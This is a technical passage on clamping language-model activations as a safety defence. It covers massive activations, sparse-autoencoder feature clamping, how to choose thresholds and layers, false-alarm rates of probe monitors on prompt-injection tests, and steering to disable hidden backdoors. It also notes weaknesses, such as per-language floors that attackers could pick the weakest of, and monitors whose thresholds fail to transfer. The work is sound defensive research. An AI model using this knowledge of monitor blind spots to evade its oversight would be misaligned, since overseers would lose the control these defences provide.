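A model's sensitivity to the clamped activations can matter more than any other factor in whether a clamp preserves capability. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations in the hidden states of many language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 activations were massive. They always appeared in the same two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

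To find out what these numbers do, the researchers set them to zero once, at the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
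| Massive activations set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing four unusual activations reduced the model to roughly the level of guessing, which would score about 40% on these tests. Zeroing four ordinary activations had no effect.

The reason is that once massive activations appear, later tokens direct most of their attention to the tokens that carry them. These tokens then contribute nearly the same vector everywhere, like a constant built into the network. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that when the first layer's MLP contribution was removed from only the opening token in LLaMA3 8B, the massive activations failed to form and the concentration of attention disappeared at every depth.

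Some models are less fragile. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wide range of models, this time with the usual start-of-text marker in place. The table gives perplexity on the same kind of text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
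| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would break. The most fragile models tended to be those whose activations rise sharply in the first few layers, stay flat and drop at the end, but there were exceptions. Even within the Gemma 2 family, the 2-billion-parameter model broke while the 9-billion-parameter model barely changed.

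None of these experiments used a clamp, but they suggest which clamps are dangerous. Limiting every coordinate of LLaMA2-7B to between −10 and 10 would cut an activation of 2,622 to 10, which is nearly the same as zeroing it. A limit at the 99.9th percentile would also remove massive activations, even though it changes very few values, because they make up only about 0.01% of the numbers in a layer. Setting a separate percentile limit for each coordinate would remove them too, since a coordinate that has massive activations has them on only about two tokens in a text of 4,096. To preserve massive activations, a designer would have to use the largest observed value as the limit or exempt those coordinates.

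A clamp on a projection is much less risky. A unit vector v in 4,096 dimensions has a typical coordinate of about 0.016, so an activation of 2,600 on the first token shifts that token's projection onto v by about 41, up or down. This may well put the projection far below a floor. But if the clamp then adds 41v, the massive activation changes by only about 0.6, and the whole state, which is more than 2,600 long, changes by less than 2% of its length. This would not hold if v lay mostly along one of the massive coordinates.

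### Features fixed at set values

Most measurements of capability loss from sparse autoencoder interventions come from setting features to fixed values. This changes activations on ordinary tokens too, so the measurements probably overstate the loss a clamp would cause.

In October 2024, Anthropic ran two tests of social bias and two of capability while steering 29 features one at a time. It found what it called a "sweet spot", a limited range of strengths within which steering worked without damaging the model's capabilities. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports a steadier trade-off from an attempt the same year to increase refusals in Phi-3 Mini. Higher clamp values made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, but they also made it refuse more safe ones and lowered its benchmark scores. Of the two features compared, one lowered the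 scores less at the same level of refusal, so some of the damage depends on the feature.

Farrell and colleagues got a similar result for unlearning in two small Gemma models. Pushing a single biology feature below zero removed part of the hazardous knowledge with minimal side effects outside biology. Covering more topics required changing several features at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of RMU, the fine-tuning method described earlier. The conditional version that Khoriaty and colleagues describe in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* should leave most ordinary text unaffected because it acts less often.

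Later work supports the idea that intervening less often does less harm to capability. Eshraghi and colleagues steered a random share of tokens instead of all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. In Gemma 2 2B, where they measured fluency, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. This benefit is partly offset, though, because the best steering strength rose as the share fell. A clamp should do better than random selection, since it picks the tokens that are furthest out of range.

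The effects of feature clamping also don't always grow steadily with the size of the intervention. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied implicit toxicity, where an image and a text are each harmless but harmful together. They tested LlavaGuard, a model that screens images for safety, and the general model Qwen3.5 9B. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how strongly they responded to such combinations, set the top few to zero, and used a small classifier to label each input as benign, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic from the remaining features. The table gives the probability the classifier assigned to the correct class.

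| Features set to zero | LlavaGuard: benign inputs | LlavaGuard: implicitly toxic inputs | Qwen3.5: benign inputs | Qwen3.5: implicitly toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 82.6% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 75.3% | 0% | 81.5% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 0% | 80.2% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 12.3% | 97.1% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 86.8% |

The clamp was meant to remove the toxic signal without affecting benign inputs. In LlavaGuard, clamping four or eight features achieved this, but clamping one or sixteen made every benign input read as explicitly toxic. In Qwen3.5 it never worked, as small clamps had no effect and larger ones ruined the reading of benign inputs without removing the toxic signal.

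Even in LlavaGuard's good range, the clamp does not quite preserve benign states. Without any clamp, the classifier gave benign inputs a probability of 78%, so a reading of 100% means the clamp has changed those states too, even though the change looks like an improvement. Park and colleagues also found no simple geometric rule for choosing features. One feature that pointed almost the same way as the average benign state was safe to remove by itself, while another that was nearly perpendicular to it caused the collapse.

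All of these figures come from the internal classifier. When the researchers removed the selected directions while LlavaGuard wrote its answers, unsafe responses fell only from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one judge model and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. None of the 200 harmless cases went wrong, which rules out a failure rate much above 1.5%.

### Where capability has survived

Where a clamp puts an activation predicts the damage better than how far it moves it. When Sun and colleagues replaced the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B with its average, they typically moved it by about 141, some 700 times the size of a median activation. This did no damage, and the new value was one the network might have produced there anyway. Ranger's limits on vision networks were harmless for a similar reason, since ordinary values almost never exceeded them. The damaging interventions set activations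 to values that don't normally occur there, such as zero for a massive activation or −20 for a feature that can't be negative.

LlavaGuard shows that clamping each feature to a value that is normal for it may not preserve capability. Zero is the most common value for any sparse feature, yet setting one feature to zero changed every benign reading. Presumably, that feature tends to be active alongside others, so zero is abnormal when they are active. Removing a second feature as well restored most of the benign readings.

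Capability has also survived some clamps that act on ordinary states, including the floor on the Assistant Axis and the tanh defence, which kept the quality of ordinary answers about the same. Both act at a limited number of layers, and the floor moves the state along only one of thousands of directions. The evidence for both, however, comes from the kinds of questions and instructions that assistants usually receive.

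### Damage that tests can miss

Averages over ordinary tasks can hide a large loss on unusual ones. If a floor is set at z = −2 for ordinary text, and the projection on fiction averages three standard deviations lower with the same spread, the floor is at z = 1 for fiction. It would then bind on 84% of fiction tokens and shift the projection by an average of 1.08σ, about 128 times as much as on ordinary text. If fiction made up 1% of a test set, it would account for more than half of the total shift, but even complete failure on it would lower the overall score by only one point.

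Whether an intervention appears to preserve capability also depends on the format of the test. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off hidden backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. The same problem should arise with clamping, or any other intervention on the hidden state. A multiple-choice question often needs only one token, and the right letter only has to score higher than three others, while a written answer needs hundreds of tokens in a row. If an intervention gave each token a 0.5% chance of derailing the text, a one-token test would lose at most half a percentage point, but 78% of 300-token answers would derail at least once.

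A single score can also improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tested steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. The aggregate metric did not show this difference. *SteeringSafety* (2025) checks for side effects by testing several behaviours after each intervention, with separate datasets for harmful answers, implicit bias and explicit bias. These tests would show whether a vector meant to reduce harmful answers also made a model more prejudiced.

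A test set for a clamp should concentrate on inputs where the clamp changes the activations. For a floor that keeps a model close to its assistant character, these include fiction with an unpleasant narrator, long role-play, and verse or dialect. They also include emotional support and philosophical conversations about AI, where the projection fell furthest even without a jailbreak. The set should also contain harmless questions that sound dangerous, to detect excessive refusals, and prompts in other languages, because the average projection differs between languages.

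Many of these tasks have no correct answer, so people or judge models would have to compare clamped and unclamped replies without knowing which is which. They should check whether villains in fiction are still villainous, and whether clamping has made emotional support colder as well as safer.

Designers could log the clamp's corrections by category to see which inputs need close attention before they grade any answers. Running the model with and without the clamp on the same questions also makes small losses much easier to detect. At 80% accuracy, distinguishing a one-point drop from noise takes about 12,800 questions per version if the two versions answer different questions. If they answer the same questions and only 4% of the results differ, about 1,600 are enough.

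## Choosing the threshold and the layers

A stricter clamp tends to prevent more harm but also to reduce capability more. Let H(τ, L) be the share of attacks that still succeed when a clamp with threshold τ runs at a set of layers L, and C(τ, L) the loss on ordinary tasks. A designer can minimise a weighted sum H + wC, or fix the largest acceptable C and minimise H. Fixing C is easier to defend, because the designer doesn't have to choose w, which sets how much a loss on ordinary tasks counts against a successful attack. Neither H nor C has a formula, so the designer has to measure them by running the model at every candidate setting.

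### Rules that propose a threshold

The simplest rule is to record the projection on normal text and set the floor at a low percentile of those values, such as the 1st. This needs no examples of bad behaviour, but without them the designer doesn't learn where bad behaviour begins.

A midpoint rule uses examples of both kinds. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* needs a floor that lets a model describe a hidden habit in English, such as switching to French, without acting it out. At each layer it sets

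τ_ℓ = ½ (99th percentile of bad answers + 1st percentile of good answers).

If nearly all bad answers have projections below 4 and nearly all good ones above 8, the floor is the midpoint, 6. If the two sets overlap, with bad answers reaching 8 and good ones going down to 4, the floor is still 6, but it misses some bad answers and changes some good ones. In the paper's data, the two sets did not overlap at any of the 40 layers, and the gap between them widened towards the late layers. Raw projections also grew steeply in the late layers, so each layer needs its own limit.

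The paper had only 97 bad answers and 18 good ones, all from steering experiments on the French model, so it tried estimating the floor from the 168 pairs of example texts used to find the direction. The table compares the results of using the floor as a penalty in training.

| Rule for the floor | Responses describing the habit in clear English | Responses in French |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, from the steering experiments | 16.6% | 7 of 500 |
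| Midpoint, from the 168 pairs | 4.2% | 1 of 500 |
| A quarter of the way from the bad answers' 75th percentile to the lowest good answer, from the 168 pairs | 29.6% | 1 of 500 |

Both sets of floors from the 168 pairs followed the original floors closely from layer to layer (R² of 0.93 and 0.94), yet one set gave seven times as many clear descriptions as the other. Some of that difference is probably noise between training runs, but a rule can still only provide a starting point for the search.

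### Searching for the best trade

Lu and colleagues computed the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections at each layer and used each as a floor for activation capping. They tested each floor with the three widths of layer band described earlier, moving the centre of the band in steps of two layers in Qwen and four in Llama. They looked for Pareto-optimal settings, where no other setting does better on harm or capability without doing worse on the other. The 25th percentile worked best in both models, at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

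The best setting was different even for a closely related direction. When Lu and colleagues instead capped activations along the first principal component of the role vectors, Qwen did best with the cap at the 1st percentile and in a slightly earlier band of layers.

Switching a clamp on or off at each of 32 layers gives about 4.3 billion combinations, even with a fixed threshold, so trying them all is impractical. Gao and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings for Activation Boundary Defense, the tanh clamp against jailbreaks. This method fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far, tests a new setting where the model predicts a high score or is very uncertain, and updates the model with the result.

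The score described earlier gives a weight of 0.8 to the share of attacks refused and 0.2 to the share of layers left unclamped, so in a model with 32 layers, each extra clamped layer lowers the score by 0.2/32 = 0.00625. Blocking another 0.8% of the attacks, or about three of the 400 prompts used for tuning, offsets this penalty. The score does not include capability, so the penalty is the same however tightly the layer is clamped. The layer means also came from these 400 prompts, but the final test used different prompts.

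The search mostly selected low and middle layers, whereas activation capping worked best about 70% to 90% of the way through the network. These results are compatible because the two methods limit different quantities in different models, but they mean that a designer can't assume in advance which depth will work well.

When many settings are tested, the best score is partly due to luck, as with the benchmark scores for activation capping. For its run-time version, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* tried 126 combinations of steering setting, layer window and threshold scale, and scored each on 36 answers. If every combination had a true success rate of 20%, the best of the 126 would typically score just under 40%. The paper avoided reporting such an inflated score by retesting the best combination on 100 other prompts, which gave the 8% mentioned earlier.

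### How often the chosen floor binds

Lu and colleagues don't report how often their floor binds, either in the paper or its appendices. The earlier estimate that it binds on about half of ordinary tokens is based on their note that the 25th percentile lies close to the mean projection of ordinary Assistant responses. At that rate, the floor would bind at least once in almost every ordinary answer.

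The true share is probably somewhat lower. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* found that Qwen's average ordinary state in English lies above the floor. If the distribution were normal and its mean were half a standard deviation above the floor, the floor would bind on 31% of tokens. The share may be even lower for code and mathematics, because the mean was calculated from ordinary responses to 240 questions, largely about opinions and advice, and coding kept projections high in the simulated conversations.

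The note about the 25th percentile is puzzling, though. The percentiles come from 912,000 responses, most of which the models wrote under prompts asking for a character other than the Assistant. The axis points from role-play towards the Assistant, so ordinary responses should lie near the top of the distribution, well above the 25th percentile.

Lu and colleagues probably count percentiles down from the Assistant end. In an appendix, they call the 1st percentile a stricter cap than the 25th, which is true of a floor only if they count that way. The description published with their code also presents capping as stopping activations from exceeding a threshold, which would fit a direction stored with its sign reversed. If so, their floor is at what most people would call the 75th percentile and would take effect on about three quarters of the calibration responses. Anyone who copies "the 25th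 percentile" and counts from the bottom would then get a much weaker clamp.

A percentile of mixed data also depends on the mixture, so adding more roles such as pirates and demons would lower this floor even if the model stayed the same. Percentiles computed only on ordinary text avoid this problem.

### From tokens to answers

As the earlier example of a 300-token reply showed, a clamp that binds on few tokens can still affect most answers. If a limit binds on each token with probability p, and the tokens are independent, the share of n-token answers in which it binds at least once is

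1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 300, that is 95%.

Tokens are not independent, which can change this figure. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026; not the Gao behind Activation Boundary Defense) works out the same problem for probes that raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. Without any assumption about dependence, the share of answers affected can lie anywhere between p and np, up to a maximum of 100%. Here, that range is 1% to 100%.

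The next table covers the case where tokens cross the limit in runs, and either all the tokens in a run cross it or none do. The limit is still crossed by 1% of tokens, an average of three per answer.

| Length of a run | Answers affected | Tokens changed in an affected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 95% | 3 |
| 10 tokens | 26% | 12 |
| 30 tokens | 10% | 31 |
| 300 tokens | 1% | 300 |

Clustering leaves most answers unchanged and concentrates the changes in a few, probably unusual ones such as a villain's monologue. Dependence between tokens can also spread the changes across more answers. For example, massive activations can shift the projection of a text's first token, and a limit that takes effect only there changes one token in 300 but alters every answer.

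It is safer to set the limit from the start by the share of ordinary answers it would affect. For a floor, the designer takes the lowest projection in each ordinary answer and places the floor at a low percentile of those minima. If the clamp covers several layers, an answer counts as affected when the clamp binds at any of them. This share can be measured from runs without the clamp, because an answer in which no layer binds is the same with or without it. Measuring how often the clamp binds at each higher layer requires clamped runs, because those rates change once a lower layer has been clamped.

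A limit has more chances to bind in a longer text. If tokens are independent, the limit can bind on at most about 0.017% of tokens in 300-token answers to leave 95% of them unchanged, and on only 0.001% in 5,000-token answers. A floor tuned on short replies can therefore bind in most long reasoning traces even if the model's character never drifts. Lu and colleagues recommend turning reasoning off when using their code. The chance of binding also grows with the number of answers in a conversation. Gao calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5% on single attempts becomes 40% over ten independent attempts.

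### How many examples a tail limit needs

Suppose a designer records one value from each of m normal examples and sets a ceiling at the largest. The ceiling is too low if more than 5% of future normal examples would exceed it. That can happen only if all m examples happened to fall in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. With 59 independent examples, this probability drops below 5% for the first time. The largest of 59 values is therefore at or above the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. In general,

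m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α),

where α is the share of normal examples that may exceed the limit and δ the accepted risk of being wrong.

| Share that may exceed the limit, α | Independent examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same numbers apply to a floor set at the smallest value. If the floor is the lowest of the 18 good answers used for the midpoint rule, the guarantee is only that at most 15% of future good answers will fall below it.

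A limit at the most extreme value is also loose. On average, a new example exceeds the largest of 59 values only 1.7% of the time, so the limit is usually well above the 95th percentile. With more data, the designer can tighten the limit at the same level of confidence. According to Gao, the second largest of 100 values can serve as a 5% limit, as can the twelfth largest of 372.

All of this requires independent examples. Tokens from one conversation are not independent, because they share a language, a topic, a user and a character, and the network computes each one by attending to those before it. Thousands of tokens from a chat about tax therefore reveal little about the next user's poem. A conversation counts as one example, and conversations written from the same template may together count as one. In a test of web agents, Gao had only 23 independent task templates for normal behaviour,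 too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure did not set a threshold. The 912,000 responses used for activation capping reuse the same 240 questions, so they also count as far fewer than 912,000 independent examples.

A threshold set from enough examples is reliable, but it may still be useless. One of the probes Gao tested ranked a random unsafe run above a random safe one 92% of the time. With its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run.

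### Where thresholds fail to transfer

A threshold can also fail because the data in use differ from the calibration data. In AgentDojo, a test of whether AI agents obey instructions planted in their tools' output, Gao set thresholds on 100 normal cases so that at most 10% would raise an alarm. On new tasks, 18.7% to 20.0% of normal cases raised one, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 0.2% of the time. False alarms can also be concentrated in one group of tasks. For a comparison monitor that reads only the text, the false-alarm rate at the 5% setting was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging app Slack, which accounted for every false alarm.

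The most direct evidence about clamps comes from a comparison of languages. In November 2026, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reported extracting the Assistant Axis again on Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using translated prompts. At layers 46 to 53, the average ordinary state was above the English floor only in English. This floor would therefore leave the average English state unchanged but raise the average state in each of the other 30 languages.

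The shift would be largest in languages with little text online. The correlation between a language's position on the English axis and its share of web pages was 0.83 in Qwen, 0.86 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.66 in Llama 3.3 70B. Chinese is a partial exception. Its ordinary state lay closer to the Assistant end than any other non-English language's, but its own axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English one.

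The axes also differ between languages. Their cosine with the English axis averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Noise explains only part of this difference, since two separate extractions agreed at 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili. The study measured these cosines at layer 32, and the axes were more alike in later layers, where the floor acts.

An English floor is therefore stricter in other languages, so the more obvious risk is damage to ordinary answers. The study did not run the clamped model in those languages, so it did not measure how much damage the floor does or how much extra protection it gives. Its steering tests in nine languages suggest that the choice of axis matters less than the threshold. Steering away from the Assistant produced harmful answers 2.1 percentage points more often along a language's own axis than along the English one. For steering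 towards the Assistant, the difference was statistically significant only at the weakest strength, where it was 1.8 points.

If each language had its own lower floor, an attacker could translate a request into whichever language had the weakest protection. The floor would also have to fit into a narrower gap in low-resource languages, which have little text online. Among the eight languages where the study could measure the gap, the distance between harmful role-play answers and the ordinary state was 5.7% of that state's length in low-resource languages and 8.0% in high-resource ones, though the estimates are rough.

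The midpoint rule may transfer to new models even if the floors have to be recomputed. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* moved its method from Qwen3 14B to Gemma 4 12B by recomputing the directions and floors with the midpoint rule. Across four hidden behaviours, the adapted Gemma models described their own behaviour on 62% of prompts, compared with an average of 66% for Qwen. The floor is only one part of that method, so this is weak evidence about floors alone. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly recommends recalibrating a much simpler limit, the maximum length of a model's output, whenever the model, prompt template, task or reasoning mode changes.

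### A worked procedure

The following procedure combines these points for a floor on one direction. The numbers in it are invented.

1. Before running anything, fix the unit (here, a reply), the harmful behaviours to test, and the largest acceptable loss of capability (here, 1 point).
2. Divide ordinary conversations and attacks into separate sets for fitting, selecting and testing. Keep all text from the same user, question or attack template in one set.
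3. On the fitting set, compute the direction at each layer, along with the mean μ_ℓ and standard deviation σ_ℓ of the ordinary projections. Set each layer's floor at μ_ℓ − kσ_ℓ, so that a single number k controls all the floors in comparable units.
4. On the selection set, run several bands of layers with several values of k. Reject settings that lose too much capability. Among the rest, take the loosest one whose harm rate is within 3 points of the lowest.

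For one band of layers, step 4 might give these results:

| k | Ordinary replies affected | Successful attacks | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 0% | 60% | 80.0 |
| 4 | 1% | 52% | 80.0 |
| 3 | 12% | 41% | 79.8 |
| 2 | 46% | 33% | 79.5 |
| 1 | 95% | 31% | 78.1 |
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 76.0 |

Setting k to 1 or 0 loses more than a point. Of the other values, k = 2 has the lowest harm rate, 8 points below k = 3, so the designer chooses it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* selects length caps in much the same way, taking the smallest cap whose accuracy is within a stated tolerance of the best.

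5. Run the chosen setting once on the test set and report that result, even if attacks now succeed 36% of the time instead of 33%.
6. In use, record for each layer, language and type of task how often the floor binds and how far it moves the state. Checking a 5% limit in one language takes at least 59 independent replies. For all 31 languages to pass together with 95% confidence, it takes 126 replies in each.
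7. Recalibrate after any change to the model's weights, the system prompt, the reasoning mode or the serving software. Also recalibrate if the binding rate moves. With 1,000 ordinary replies from separate conversations, a true rate of 46% would rarely give a reading below 41% or above 51%. A steady rate can't show that the floor still prevents harm, so the designer should also repeat the attack tests on a fixed schedule, with new attacks each time.
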